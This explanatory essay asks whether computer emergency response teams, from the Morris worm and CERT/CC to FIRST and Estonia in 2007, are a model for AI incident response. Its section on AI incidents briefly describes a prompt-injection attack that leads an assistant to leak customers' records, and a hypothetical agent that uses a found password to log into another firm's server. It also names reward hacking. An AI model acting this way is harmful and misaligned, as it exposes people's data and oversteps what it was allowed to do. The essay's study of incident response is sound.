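# Computer emergency response teams as a precedent for AI incident response

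## What an emergency response team does

A computer emergency response team is a standing group that receives reports of computer security incidents and coordinates the response to them. The United States set up the first one in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted the early internet, and many countries now have their own. Since 2023, governments, companies and universities have been trying to build a similar body for artificial intelligence, which people could call when somebody attacks an AI system or when the system itself does damage. Whether the older teams are a good model depends on which stages of an emergency they speed up, because different people control each stage, and a team that helps a great deal with one may do nothing for the next.

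### Incidents, vulnerabilities and teams

The usual American definitions of "event" and "incident" come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's guide, defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computer or network, such as a login. An incident is an occurrence that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of the systems that hold it. A violation of law or security policy, or an imminent threat of one, is also an incident.

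A vulnerability is a weakness that lets somebody break a security policy. It may be a programming mistake, a bad design decision or a careless setting. A patch is a change to the software that removes the weakness. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded in 1988, distinguishes between a vulnerable product and a vulnerable installed copy of it. For example, Microsoft is responsible for patching Windows, but a particular server that runs Windows stays vulnerable until whoever looks after it installs the patch.

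Vulnerabilities and incidents can occur separately. An attacker with a stolen password can break in without exploiting a software flaw, and a flaw may never lead to an incident if a friendly researcher finds it first.

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) serves a defined group of clients, which may be one company, a university, a research network or a whole country. A national team is one that a government recognizes as responsible for incident response for the country, and it can be inside or outside the government. In *Coordinator*, CERT/CC distinguishes formal teams, whose main job is incident response, from ad hoc teams assembled after an incident has started. The case for a standing team is that its members are already assembled before anything goes wrong. Services vary widely between teams. FIRST (2019), the worldwide membership body of response teams, publishes a catalog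 of possible services and expects no team to offer all of them.

### One report, from intake to follow-up

Suppose a small company sells a file-transfer program to hospitals, and a security researcher finds she can read anyone's files by changing a web address. This example is invented, but it follows the procedure CERT/CC describes for the reports it handles.

The researcher looks for somewhere to report the flaw and finds only a sales address, so she fills in CERT/CC's reporting form, a step called intake. By submitting it, she accepts that CERT/CC will manage the timetable and make the final decision on what it publishes. The information remains hers, and she may publish it herself at any time.

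The next step is triage, in which an analyst checks whether the report is accurate and decides whether to take the case. CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because the flaws are minor or because it lacks the time or staff.

The analyst then tries to reach the company, which can be difficult. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) reports that makers of software-based products are often unprepared to receive vulnerability reports from outsiders, and that many newcomers react with something like the stages of grief. Once someone answers, CERT/CC asks whether the flaw is real, whether a recent or coming release already deals with it, when a fix might be ready, and what else the engineers need. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first attempt at contact, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner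 if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard.

The company's engineers then analyze the problem to find its cause and write a patch, and CERT/CC helps them develop and test it if necessary. Meanwhile, someone has to find out who else has the problem, which the company may be badly placed to do. If the faulty code comes from a library that other firms also build into their products, those firms need a private warning before the news is out.

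A week or two before the agreed date, CERT/CC sends the company and the researcher a draft of the advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and how users can get the patch or protect themselves without it. CERT/CC includes the company's statement word for word, even when the company disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

Much work remains after publication. The flaw needs an entry in the CVE list, a public catalog that gives each known flaw a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The company may want to add to its statement, and the hospitals still have to install the patch.

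### A coordinator with little power

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* includes a table of roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice of telling the maker about a flaw first and the public later. The vendor prepares patches, and the deployer, meaning whoever runs the software, installs them. A coordinator such as CERT/CC receives, checks and ranks reports, coordinates the parties when there are several, develops advice and workarounds, and publishes. CERT/CC was not responsible for preparing patches, and the table gives the coordinator no role in deploying them.

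A response team usually can't give orders. Nelson and colleagues observe that organizations cooperating on a shared attack are usually peers, with no authority over one another. But a company may give its own team the power to disconnect a machine, and national teams often have some oversight of how critical infrastructure deals with vulnerabilities. *Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response* (Brownlee and Guttman, 1998), an early statement of good practice on the internet, gives a team's authority its own heading, separate from its services. A body like CERT/CC applies pressure mainly by setting a date for publishing a vulnerability. CERT/CC's staff consider 45 days a tough deadline for a large organization and think a shorter one would not realistically help.

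An emergency response team that doesn't write patches can do little, at least directly, to make them arrive sooner, and this limit matters to anyone who wants to copy the model. The team can remove delays that happen because people don't know whom to call or what someone else worked out the day before.

### Six steps and a race

Splitting the response into six steps shows where the time goes. The table shows these steps for the hospital example, with invented durations for the case in which the researcher has no team to help her and follows up with the company herself.

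| Step | What has to happen | Who does it in the example | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the flaw or the attack | The researcher | – |
| Contact | The news reaches a person who can act on it | The researcher | 10 |
| Diagnosis | Someone works out the cause and how far the trouble extends | The company's engineers | 5 |
| Decision | Someone with authority chooses a course of action and accepts its cost | The company's managers | 2 |
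| Repair | Someone produces a remedy that works | The company's engineers | 20 |
| Adoption | Everyone affected puts the remedy in place | The hospitals | 30 |

These steps closely match the phases CERT/CC describes: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public notice and deployment. Decision is listed separately because an organization can know exactly what is wrong and still spend days arguing about whether to shut a service down. Such decisions involve trade-offs. For example, removing an intruder right away restores normal work, but watching him for a while may reveal what else he has broken into.

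When the six steps follow one another, the response time is the sum of their durations. In practice some steps overlap, and the response time is then the duration of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

The researcher in the example found the flaw before anyone used it against the hospitals. The time between her discovery and the first attack is the warning time. The five steps after detection take 10 + 5 + 2 + 20 + 30 = 67 days, so if the warning time is 60 days, the slowest hospitals will still be unprotected when the first attack comes.

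Now suppose she goes to CERT/CC and an analyst there reaches the right engineer within a day. Contact falls from ten days to one, the total falls to 58 days, and the last hospital is safe two days before the first attack. But faster contact can save at most the ten days that contact took. If the first attack comes on day 40 instead, it can't protect the slowest hospitals, because the other four steps take 57 days by themselves.

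This is a bit too stark, because hospitals adopt the patch one at a time, and those that install it early are safe whatever the others do. Hospitals can also often put a workaround in place much faster than a patch. After a phone call, a hospital could be safe the same afternoon by taking the program off the internet, if a manager is willing to put up with the inconvenience. So a warning that comes too late for the patch may still come in time for a workaround, provided that someone can decide quickly.

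For each historical case, we should therefore ask which of the six steps a standing body shortened, and whether those steps took most of the time.

### The life cycle in NIST's guide

NIST's guide, Special Publication 800-61, divides up the same work from the point of view of a single organization. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces the guide back to a 1991 NIST publication. NIST published the first edition in 2004 and further editions in 2012 and 2025.

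The 2012 edition presented incident response as a circle of four phases. An organization prepares; it detects and analyzes an incident; it contains the damage, eradicates the cause and recovers; and afterwards it holds a review, whose lessons feed into the next round of preparation. This is still how many practitioners think of it. In the program that NIST (2026) published for a workshop on AI incidents that May, the head of Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team described the guide by its four phases, a year after NIST had replaced them. (He also warned that organizations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans.)

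According to Nelson and colleagues, the older circular model of incident response suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow in scope, and a separate team could usually finish the job within a day or two. Incidents now happen often, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organization that saves its lessons for the end may suffer the next incident before it has learned anything from the last one. The 2025 edition instead uses six functions from NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework. Three of them (govern, identify and protect) are continuous groundwork, and the other three (detect, respond and recover) make up the incident response itself. The organization applies lessons from any function to all six as soon as it learns them.

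The new edition also drops most of the practical instruction. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of how to respond change too often and differ too much between organizations for a fixed document to cover. They refer readers to other sources for procedures, including playbooks, which set out the steps to take in a particular kind of incident. They think staff may choose containment measures more quickly when the organization has settled its criteria beforehand. This is plausible, but they cite no measurements to support it.

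The guide's categories don't work well for comparing incidents that affect many organizations. Contact with outsiders is one part of "respond", and adoption hardly comes up as a separate problem, because an organization that follows the guide is restoring its own machines and doesn't have to wait for many others to restore theirs.

### Four kinds of AI incident

An AI incident is an event that causes harm or a serious risk of harm because someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or because the system malfunctions or acts outside its task.

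Attacks are the most familiar kind of incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation at the same NIST workshop, defines them by applying the ordinary notion of a security incident to AI systems, using wording from a federal playbook. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email that cause a customer-service assistant to send the attacker other customers' records.

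In a case of misuse, the system may work as designed, and the harm comes from the person using it. One of Raunak and Cihon's examples is a government that runs hacking operations through multiple accounts with an AI provider. There may be nothing to patch, and the provider's obvious remedy is to find and close the accounts. Nelson points out that in some incidents only the attacker is using AI, so the victims may not own an AI system.

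A malfunction can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI system that helps run a water plant might misread a sensor and recommend the wrong dose of chlorine. Raunak and Cihon also count made-up facts as malfunctions, along with flattery that encourages a user's delusions.

Finally, an AI agent may act outside its task. An agent is an AI system that carries out work in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its software tests, and the agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to log in to another firm's server. No one attacked the agent or told it to do this. Raunak and Cihon's scheme had no separate category for such cases in May 2026. The closest category is reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by means its designers didn't intend, which they list as a malfunction. Federal guidance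 of October 2026 calls the serious cases "control incidents."

These kinds of incident can overlap, since hidden instructions in an email may be what sends an agent off course. They are still worth distinguishing because different people carry out the six steps in each. When an AI system is attacked, its owner is the victim and has every reason to call for help. When an agent goes off course, the victim may be a stranger who sees what looks like an ordinary break-in, while the agent's operator has the records that would explain it. Diagnosis then has to wait until the victim and the operator find each other, and a contact network could plausibly help with that.

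Getting fixes adopted may be easier for AI systems than it was for the hospitals. CERT/CC finds that companies that run their software on their own servers can often get a fix to most customers quickly, and many AI systems run this way. However, if thousands of people have already downloaded a model, its maker can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

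## The Morris worm and the founding of CERT/CC in 1988

On the evening of Wednesday, 2 November 1988, a Cornell University graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. The internet then linked about 60,000 machines, most of them at universities, laboratories and military sites. It included ARPANET, which the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had started in 1969, and MILNET, an unclassified military network that split off from ARPANET in 1983. No one was responsible for the security of the whole network. Programmers at a handful of universities and laboratories had largely stopped the program by Friday night. About six weeks after the outbreak, DARPA announced a permanent team to respond to future outbreaks.

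### How the worm got in and why machines slowed down

Two detailed accounts come from people who fought the program: Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), written from Purdue University, and Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), written from MIT. Spafford calls the program a worm because it ran and spread by itself, while Eichin and Rochlis call it a virus, as most officials did at the time.

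The worm could run on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers that used a version of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. One way it got in was through sendmail, the program that delivered email. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a tester address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving computer would then run the commands. Several people had warned Berkeley that an earlier release came with this option switched on, but it was still on in the next release.

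The worm also got in through finger, a service that gave outsiders information about a computer's users. The finger program set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked whether the request would fit. The worm sent 536 bytes. The excess overwrote the address where the program would resume, so the program ran instructions hidden in the request. This attack worked only on VAX machines.

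The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept a scrambled version of every user's password in a file that anyone on the machine could read, so the worm could scramble its own guesses and look for matches without triggering an alarm. It tried variations on the user's name, then a list of 432 words, then the computer's spelling dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that these guesses broke more than half of their passwords. People often used the same password on several machines, and many machines accepted logins from neighboring machines without a password, so one correct guess could give the worm access to several more computers.

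However it got in, the worm first sent 99 lines of program text to the victim's computer. The compiler on that computer turned the text into a small program it could run, which then fetched the rest of the worm.

The worm did its damage by running too many copies of itself, not by deleting files. Morris had tried to prevent this by making each new copy look for another on the same machine. If it found one, one of the two would quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and kept running, so a machine infected 70 times would keep about ten copies even if the check worked perfectly. The check was also unreliable. A copy that was due to quit first spent a long time guessing passwords, and the check could time out on a busy machine, so copies accumulated fastest on machines that already had too many.

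Spafford thinks the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload. *The Internet Worm Program*, his first technical analysis, was based on two independent reconstructions of the worm's code. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting to run on one machine rose to 100 within about an hour of infection. Such a machine normally had fewer than ten.

The overload also led people to notice the worm within hours, so its fast detection owed a good deal to Morris's mistakes. *Computer Security* (1989), a General Accounting Office report to Congress, cites computer experts who warned that a slightly improved version could have gone unnoticed for weeks while it altered files.

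### Where the figure of 6,000 computers comes from

Most accounts say the worm infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet. The 60,000 figure comes from a talk to internet engineers in October 1988. The 6,000 figure goes back to Thursday night, when a Boston television crew visited MIT. James Bruce, MIT's vice president for information systems, and Jeffrey Schiller, who managed its network, estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 computers. Eichin and Rochlis call that rate "a pure guess." Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and many did not explain how they had reached 6,000.

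The figure of 6,000 infected machines is probably too high, although nobody made an official count. GAO points out that other sites didn't necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked internet users estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 machines were infected. Spafford's estimate of less than 5 percent of machines also implies fewer than 3,000.

The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end must be too low if two laboratories' own estimates are right, because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported losses of $100,000 and NASA's Ames Research Center another $72,500. Most of this was staff time. Livermore says in its own history of the episode that only six of its computers were infected, so a site could spend a lot on the worm even when few of its computers were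 infected.

### From Wednesday night to Friday night

The worm started at Cornell at about 5 p.m. on Wednesday (all times are Eastern), and by 9 p.m. people at Stanford and the RAND Corporation had noticed it. It reached a machine at Berkeley shortly after 10 p.m., where Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley saw an unusual load. By 11:40 p.m. the Berkeley group knew that the worm was using sendmail and passwordless logins, and they began switching off other services as a precaution.

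Peter Yee then posted the first public warning to a mailing list for network engineers. Eichin and Rochlis put the time at 2:28 a.m. on Thursday, and Spafford puts it ten minutes later. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), which a branch of the National Security Agency compiled the following week, put it at 11:28 p.m. on Wednesday. That is probably a time-zone error, because 11:28 p.m. in California is 2:28 a.m. on the East Coast.

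At 3:34 a.m. a second warning went to the same list, this one anonymous. Andy Sudduth of Harvard had sent it after Morris telephoned him. It gave three steps that would stop the worm, including repairing or switching off finger. As far as Eichin and Rochlis know, none of the defenders had yet found the finger flaw.

The message got stuck at a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis write that it took 26 hours to reach MIT, and later accounts, including one in the magazine Communications of the ACM, repeat this. But the mail headers that Eichin and Rochlis print beside their account show the message arriving at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, about 50 hours after it was sent. They first saw it that afternoon, when the worm was almost gone.

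Meanwhile, the Berkeley group had a fix for sendmail by about 4 a.m. on Thursday, and Keith Bostic posted it just before 6 a.m. He also advised people to rename their compilers. The worm couldn't build itself without a compiler, so this stopgap protected machines even against routes of infection that nobody had discovered yet.

Many of the people who needed this advice couldn't get it. At 7:30 a.m. Spafford found Purdue's machines so overloaded that he couldn't read his mail, which included Bostic's fix. He assumed an old hardware fault was the cause and asked for a restart. He read the message at 8:18 a.m. and forwarded it to more than 30 administrators and several public lists. Most of the recipients hadn't heard of the worm before. His copy to the University of Maryland didn't arrive until 9 p.m.

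Dealing with the finger flaw took the rest of Thursday. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the attack at about 8 a.m. and emailed a colleague there, who didn't read the message for more than 12 hours. At 6 p.m. Ron Hoffmann at MIT saw the worm coming from a machine that already had the sendmail fix and realized it must have got in through finger. Two programmers at Purdue reached the same conclusion at about the same time, but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the campus. Bill Sommerfeld at MIT recreated the attack and phoned Berkeley, but posted nothing until after midnight. A description of the flaw did reach the other defenders early in the evening, in a message from somebody at the University of Rochester, and Bostic posted a fix later that night.

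The MIT and Berkeley groups spent Thursday night decompiling the worm, turning its machine code back into text that a programmer can read. MIT finished at 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley at 9 a.m. By Friday evening most sites were free of the worm, although some stayed off the internet for more than three weeks because they no longer trusted it.

### How much of the time went on finding people

The Berkeley group took about an hour and a half to find the worm's first ways in and about six hours to write a fix for sendmail. Wang understood the finger attack after ten hours. The complete decompilation took more than 30 hours, but it wasn't needed to stop the worm and mainly served to make sure that the worm hadn't damaged files or left something behind to go off later.

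News of these findings often traveled more slowly than the findings themselves came.

| What someone knew | When they knew or sent it | When others got it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger needed repair (Sudduth) | Thursday, 3:34 a.m. | MIT, Saturday, 5:59 a.m. | 50 hours |
| A fix for sendmail (Berkeley) | Thursday, about 6 a.m. | Los Alamos National Laboratory, Thursday evening | About 12 hours |
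| The sendmail fix did not keep the worm out by itself (Livermore) | Thursday, 6:30 a.m. | Public lists, after Purdue staff found the same thing, 2:50 p.m. | 8 hours |
| How the finger attack worked (Wang) | Thursday, 8:07 a.m. | Other defenders, from Rochester, about 7:30 p.m. | 11 hours |
| The forwarded warning (Spafford) | Thursday, 8:18 a.m. | University of Maryland, 9 p.m. | 13 hours |

If Wang had been able to call a desk that kept everyone's phone numbers, the warning about finger could have gone out on Thursday morning, about 11 hours earlier than it did. The emergency lasted roughly two days. Eleven hours is a generous estimate of the time a response team could have saved on that one finding, because the sites would still have needed people on hand to act on the warning.

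The worm itself caused some of these delays by clogging the machines that carried the mail. Sometimes people didn't publish what they knew. According to Spafford, when he announced that the sendmail fix was insufficient, staff at Berkeley and MIT had already known for half a day. Often people didn't know how to reach each other. Eichin and Rochlis ask how many people could find the number of Ohio State University's network manager at 3 a.m. Berkeley staff found that the only quick way to get a message through the main engineering list was to phone Mark Lottor at SRI International, the research institute that ran the list, and ask him to push the queue along by hand.

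Even when responders reached each other by phone, strangers could have trouble trusting each other. When the MIT group called Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, they struggled to convince the person who answered that they weren't the attacker. They offered a number he could check in a public directory, but he never called back. Staff at Los Alamos received conflicting fixes and had no Unix expert on site, so they couldn't tell which to trust or who had written them.

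Many sites made the problem worse by disconnecting. Eichin and Rochlis call shutting off email a serious mistake, because the worm could still get in by other routes while the warnings mostly depended on email. Disconnecting machines that relayed mail for other sites cut those sites off too and delayed some important messages by as much as 20 hours.

Livermore's experience suggests that disconnecting was fine for a site that had another way to get news. Its managers cut the laboratory's connections before 5 a.m. on Thursday and kept in touch with Berkeley by telephone. They had fixes on all of their computers by noon and reconnected to the internet on Friday. Meanwhile, five national laboratories, several supercomputer centers and the National Security Agency called Livermore for help. Because its staff had started early and answered the phone, Livermore did the work of a response team for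 about a day.

William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two computer scientists at DARPA, helped the university groups check and distribute fixes and answered questions from everyone else, according to Scherlis. *Communications of the ACM* reports that they led the reaction to the worm over 72 hours, but "led" is probably too strong. Participants who met afterwards at the National Computer Security Center credited an informal network of computer scientists, and said that government staff had not done the analysis or the cleanup. The two men's experience still mattered most for what happened next, because they had influence at an agency with money.

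### From a phone tree to an institution

On Tuesday, 8 November, the National Computer Security Center held a post-mortem. It counted more than 75 attendees from universities, laboratories, the military, the FBI and the CIA. Eichin and Rochlis noticed that the makers of the vulnerable computers were absent.

The participants agreed on 11 recommendations. They called for a coordination center where system managers could report problems and get solutions, and a separate response team of specialists who had agreed in advance to be available. They also wanted a way to check who had written a fix, and a bank of telephone lines that would play recorded instructions if the network went down. They urged the government to stay on good terms with the informal network of people who had stopped the worm. Eichin and Rochlis found much of this hard to object to but doubted it would be effective.

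That same day Scherlis and Squires gave DARPA's director a memo about the worm. According to *Communications of the ACM*, they proposed a National Computer Infection Action Team, staffed around the clock, that would respond to acute emergencies and serve as a focal point for prevention and awareness.

Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reports that on 14 November Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The two agreed to put the team at the SEI.

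Senior Pentagon officials were reviewing the worm on the same day. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) credits "a few talented people" and the nature of this worm for the department's escape from catastrophe. The reviewers asked for a national center, much larger than DARPA's team, that would be open day and night and have direct access to senior decision makers. They named the prototype that the SEI was already starting for DARPA as the model.

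DARPA's press release is dated 13 December. *Claims Journal* dates the announcement to 6 December and quotes a sentence that isn't in that release, so the Pentagon may have issued two releases.

### Did the worm cause the team?

Spafford gives a different account of the founding. He writes that nobody set up a center after the post-mortem, and that a second incident so soon after the worm prompted DARPA to found the team. On 29 November an intruder used a flaw in a file-transfer program to break into a MILNET computer. Officials cut the links between MILNET and ARPANET and described this as a test, which led to two days of rumors.

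The dates are evidence against his account. The 14 November meeting is known from recollections that journalists published a quarter of a century later, so it is not strong evidence by itself. But the Pentagon's summary report already mentions the SEI's work, and it records that officials approved the report by telephone on 18 November. The text might have changed before the Secretary of Defense's office stamped it on 5 December, but the simplest explanation is that the work in Pittsburgh had begun before the second break-in, though the break-in may well have hurried the announcement.

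The worm prompted the team's founding, but it can't be the whole explanation. A German hacker had broken into American computers in 1986, and some operators refused to believe it when investigators told them, but no standing team resulted. The worm was harder to ignore because it hit most of the country's major research centers on the same night and led the late television news. It also kept Scherlis and Squires busy answering queries for three days. According to Claims Journal, they agreed afterward that they never wanted to do anything like it again.

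DARPA could act in 12 days mostly because it had very little to set up. It already sponsored the SEI, a federally funded research center, and Scherlis had worked at Carnegie Mellon before he joined the agency. DARPA also proposed to serve only the research community it already funded, so it didn't need to settle who was in charge of the internet. The Pentagon reviewers' national center needed the Commerce and Justice departments to agree, and in mid-December the Deputy Secretary of Defense was still asking someone to look over the press release.

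### What the team was for

DARPA (1988) announced that the Computer Emergency Response Team would serve research users of the internet, with a coordination center, today's CERT/CC, at the SEI. In an emergency, the team would quickly put the experts working on a problem in touch with one another, with the people whose computers were affected and with government authorities. Between emergencies, it would be a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities and would teach users about security. DARPA attached particular importance to establishing a network of contacts before an emergency, including technical experts, site managers, companies, senior decision makers and investigators.

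DARPA reasoned that computers and networks were too varied for any single organization to keep enough expertise in house. Experts elsewhere would therefore have to solve the problems, and the SEI would coordinate them. This was close to what had happened in November, but with a permanent point of contact. Of the six steps of a response, the plan mainly addressed contact. It could also shorten diagnosis by sparing four groups from discovering the same flaw separately, but other people would still have to do the repairs.

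DARPA also described the team as a prototype for similar teams in other communities, which the National Computer Security Center and NIST would help create. Scherlis later explained that a single team for everyone would never have won enough trust, and that institutions needed a safe place to share facts they didn't want to make public. The team was not obliged to handle problems on networks such as NSFNET, the National Science Foundation's research network, and Spafford worried that separate teams would coordinate badly in the next crisis and might even become rivals.

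The first emergency call came on the night of the announcement, according to Richard Pethia, the center's first director. A federal laboratory on the West Coast had found someone breaking into its computers and needed help finding out how and why. The case took ten days, about five times as long as the worm had lasted, even though the laboratory had known whom to call.

The center began as a small operation and relied on outsiders for much of its expertise, asking federal agencies and the laboratories they funded for volunteers to act as technical advisers. When *Communications of the ACM* published a retrospective on the founding about 25 years later, the center had 250 staff and a budget of $70 million, mostly from the federal government, and had moved largely from emergency response to research and preparation.

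### What GAO found in 1989

GAO published its report in June 1989, when the team was six months old. Much of it confirms the defenders' account that during the outbreak users didn't know whom to tell or how, there was no plan, and it was unclear who was supposed to protect the networks. GAO welcomed the new response centers (the Department of Energy had opened its own at Livermore in February) but didn't think they were enough, because nobody yet had the job of setting security policy for the whole internet. It recommended that the President's science advisor bring together the agencies that paid for the networks and form a group to set that policy.

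GAO also described delays that a telephone list would not have shortened. The Berkeley group could fix sendmail in six hours because it had the source code and knew the software well. Eichin and Rochlis observe that every site that made quick progress had the source code. Most owners of commercial computers didn't have it and had to wait for the manufacturer. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and finger.

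Officials at one large manufacturer told GAO that patching flaws was slow because the company sold three or four designs of computer, each with several versions of Unix. A single flaw could require about a dozen patches, and engineers had to check that none of them opened a new security hole. Some manufacturers preferred to wait for their next regular software release, which could take six to nine months.

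A patch did nothing until somebody installed it. Many of the people who looked after research computers did so alongside their own research, and some lacked the skill to apply a fix. GAO looked at two later break-ins that used a known flaw, and found that one happened before the manufacturer had supplied the patch and the other happened because the site hadn't installed it.

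## FIRST and the spread of national response teams

DARPA had planned separate response teams for separate networks, and within a year of the Morris worm several were at work, each with its own clients, funding and reporting rules. They had no agreed way to cooperate. In October 1989 another worm infected computers around the world, and the teams had trouble dealing with it, which led them to set up the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). FIRST gives its members contacts in other countries and some reason to trust what those contacts tell them.

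### The WANK worm

The worm, called WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers), infected machines on DECnet, the system that Digital Equipment Corporation sold for linking its computers. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history based partly on interviews with early leaders of response teams, reports that computer scientists at different sites analyzed the worm separately and made small errors, which hid that they were all studying the same worm. Responders later said they could have moved faster if trusted people had had a way to share what they found.

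Poor contact also slowed diagnosis because the analysts couldn't correct each other's mistakes. Slayton and Clarke don't quantify the delay. According to FIRST's own history, the teams of the time struggled with differences in language, time zone and technical conventions.

In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the CERT System. Nine of the 11 members were US government agencies, and the only foreign member was the French part of a network for space physicists. The name seemed to put CERT/CC, in Pittsburgh, at the center, so in 1992 the members changed it to FIRST. NIST's *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993) described FIRST as a coalition of government and private organizations in North America and Europe. FIRST then had 21 teams, 16 of them American.

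FIRST doesn't command anyone. Its members cooperate voluntarily, and a team that needs help from abroad has to ask for it.

### How FIRST lets strangers trust each other

During the Morris worm, programmers at MIT struggled to convince a stranger at Berkeley that they weren't the attacker. FIRST tries to establish trust between teams before an emergency. Under its 1992 rules, an existing member had to nominate a new team, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The candidate had to say whom it served, whom to contact, how it operated and how it could communicate securely. The procedure later became stricter. HostingAdvice's *FIRST Empowers Incident Response Teams to Fight Emerging Security Threats* reports that two members must support a candidate and at least one must visit it.

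Vetting a team doesn't help if an attacker can read its mail or impersonate it. In the early 1990s few people had encryption, and American law restricted its export. The teams settled on Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program whose source code had spread widely. Each team publishes a key that anyone can use to scramble a message so that only that team can read it. The team can also sign its messages so that others, even teams it has never met, can check who sent them. FIRST's 1996 conference included a "key signing party", where people confirm in person whose key is whose, and by 1998 every applicant had to supply a key.

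It is harder to check whether the other team will keep a secret. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) partly addresses this by having the sender put one of five labels on a message to show how widely recipients may share it.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know |
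| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

If a Dutch team finds stolen passwords belonging to a Korean bank's customers, it can send them to the Korean national team marked AMBER. The Korean team can then warn the bank, which is its client, without asking the Dutch team for permission. If the message had no label, the Korean team might spend a day asking what it could pass on, or guess wrong.

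NCSC New Zealand's *Russian State-Sponsored and Criminal Cyber Threat* (2022), a joint advisory by several governments, carried the least restrictive label, WHITE, which is now called CLEAR. The labels have no legal force of their own, so they depend on recipients choosing to follow them. On 1 October 2026 FIRST announced a set of worked examples of how to apply them in different situations.

Much of the trust comes from meeting in person. Kenneth van Wyk, an early member of CERT/CC who organized FIRST's first small technical meeting, told Slayton and Clarke that participants spoke more openly there than at a public conference and usually went to a restaurant afterwards. European teams set up a two-day training course, then added a Friday-night social event because participants wanted time to get to know one another. In June 2026, 700 people attended FIRST's annual conference in Denver, with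 CISA as the local host. The SEI also ran its 21st annual meeting of national teams there, according to *Representatives of The Cybersecurity Agency at the annual Conference of FIRST* (2026), published by Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency.

Chris Gibson, FIRST's chief executive, told SecurityBrief UK that organizations that already have trusted networks recover fastest. He may well be right, but he was promoting FIRST's conferences and gave no figures. Well-connected organizations probably also have more money and better staff, which would help them recover quickly even without those networks.

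In 2000, European teams began designing a standard format for incident reports that computers could process, to automate some of this work. Several teams could still report the same problem without realizing it, as they had with WANK. The format became an internet standard in 2007, but it allowed so many options that two teams had to agree on how to fill it in before they could use it. Slayton and Clarke find that most exchange of incident data remained fairly slow and depended on existing trust between partners.

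### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government prepared to move a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, the Bronze Soldier, and riots followed. A leaked cable from US Embassy Tallinn dates the first attacks on Estonian websites to 27 April. The early targets included the websites of the president, the prime minister and parliament. NATO StratCom COE's *Hybrid Threats* describes three weeks of attacks that also hit banks, news outlets and internet providers.

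The attackers mostly used distributed denial of service, in which many computers send a site more traffic than it can handle. The site's owner can see at once that something is wrong, but stopping the traffic is harder. If it fills the lines into the country, filtering at the site comes too late, and somebody has to block it further upstream. Much of the upstream network is abroad, where an Estonian official can't give orders.

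Estonia's national team, CERT-EE, was about a year old and had two people. RIA's *CERT-EE*, an account by the Estonian agency that runs the team, credits the two, Hillar Aarelaid and Tarmo Randel, with coordinating the response. The specialists who had protected online voting in the national election that March went to work for CERT-EE as soon as the crisis began. Aarelaid told American diplomats that he could call on a roster of 200 programmers and security experts, which let the team work around the clock.

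Decisions were also quick. Jaan Priisalu, who managed computer risks at Hansabank, told US Embassy Tallinn that there was no "red tape to cut through" because about ten key people in government and business had known one another for years and could reach each other directly.

CERT-EE sought help abroad through both official channels and personal acquaintances. According to Nextgov's *Lessons from Estonia* (2011), Swedes and Americans gave especially useful help. The Estonian official Lauri Almann told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that formal channels worked well but informal ones often proved vital. He also thought Estonia needed more formal arrangements. The foreign helpers didn't have to establish who was behind the attacks before blocking the traffic. This was fortunate because Russia denied involvement and investigators never proved that its government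 took part.

Preparation seems to have greatly reduced the time Estonia needed to make contact and reach decisions. Almann says the government and CERT-EE kept vital national systems running. But the attacks went on for three weeks, since blocking traffic doesn't stop anyone from sending more. The evidence comes largely from people who took part and had reason to be proud of their work, and it includes no direct comparison with a country that had no team. A larger country also could not easily leave the decisions to ten people who all know one another.

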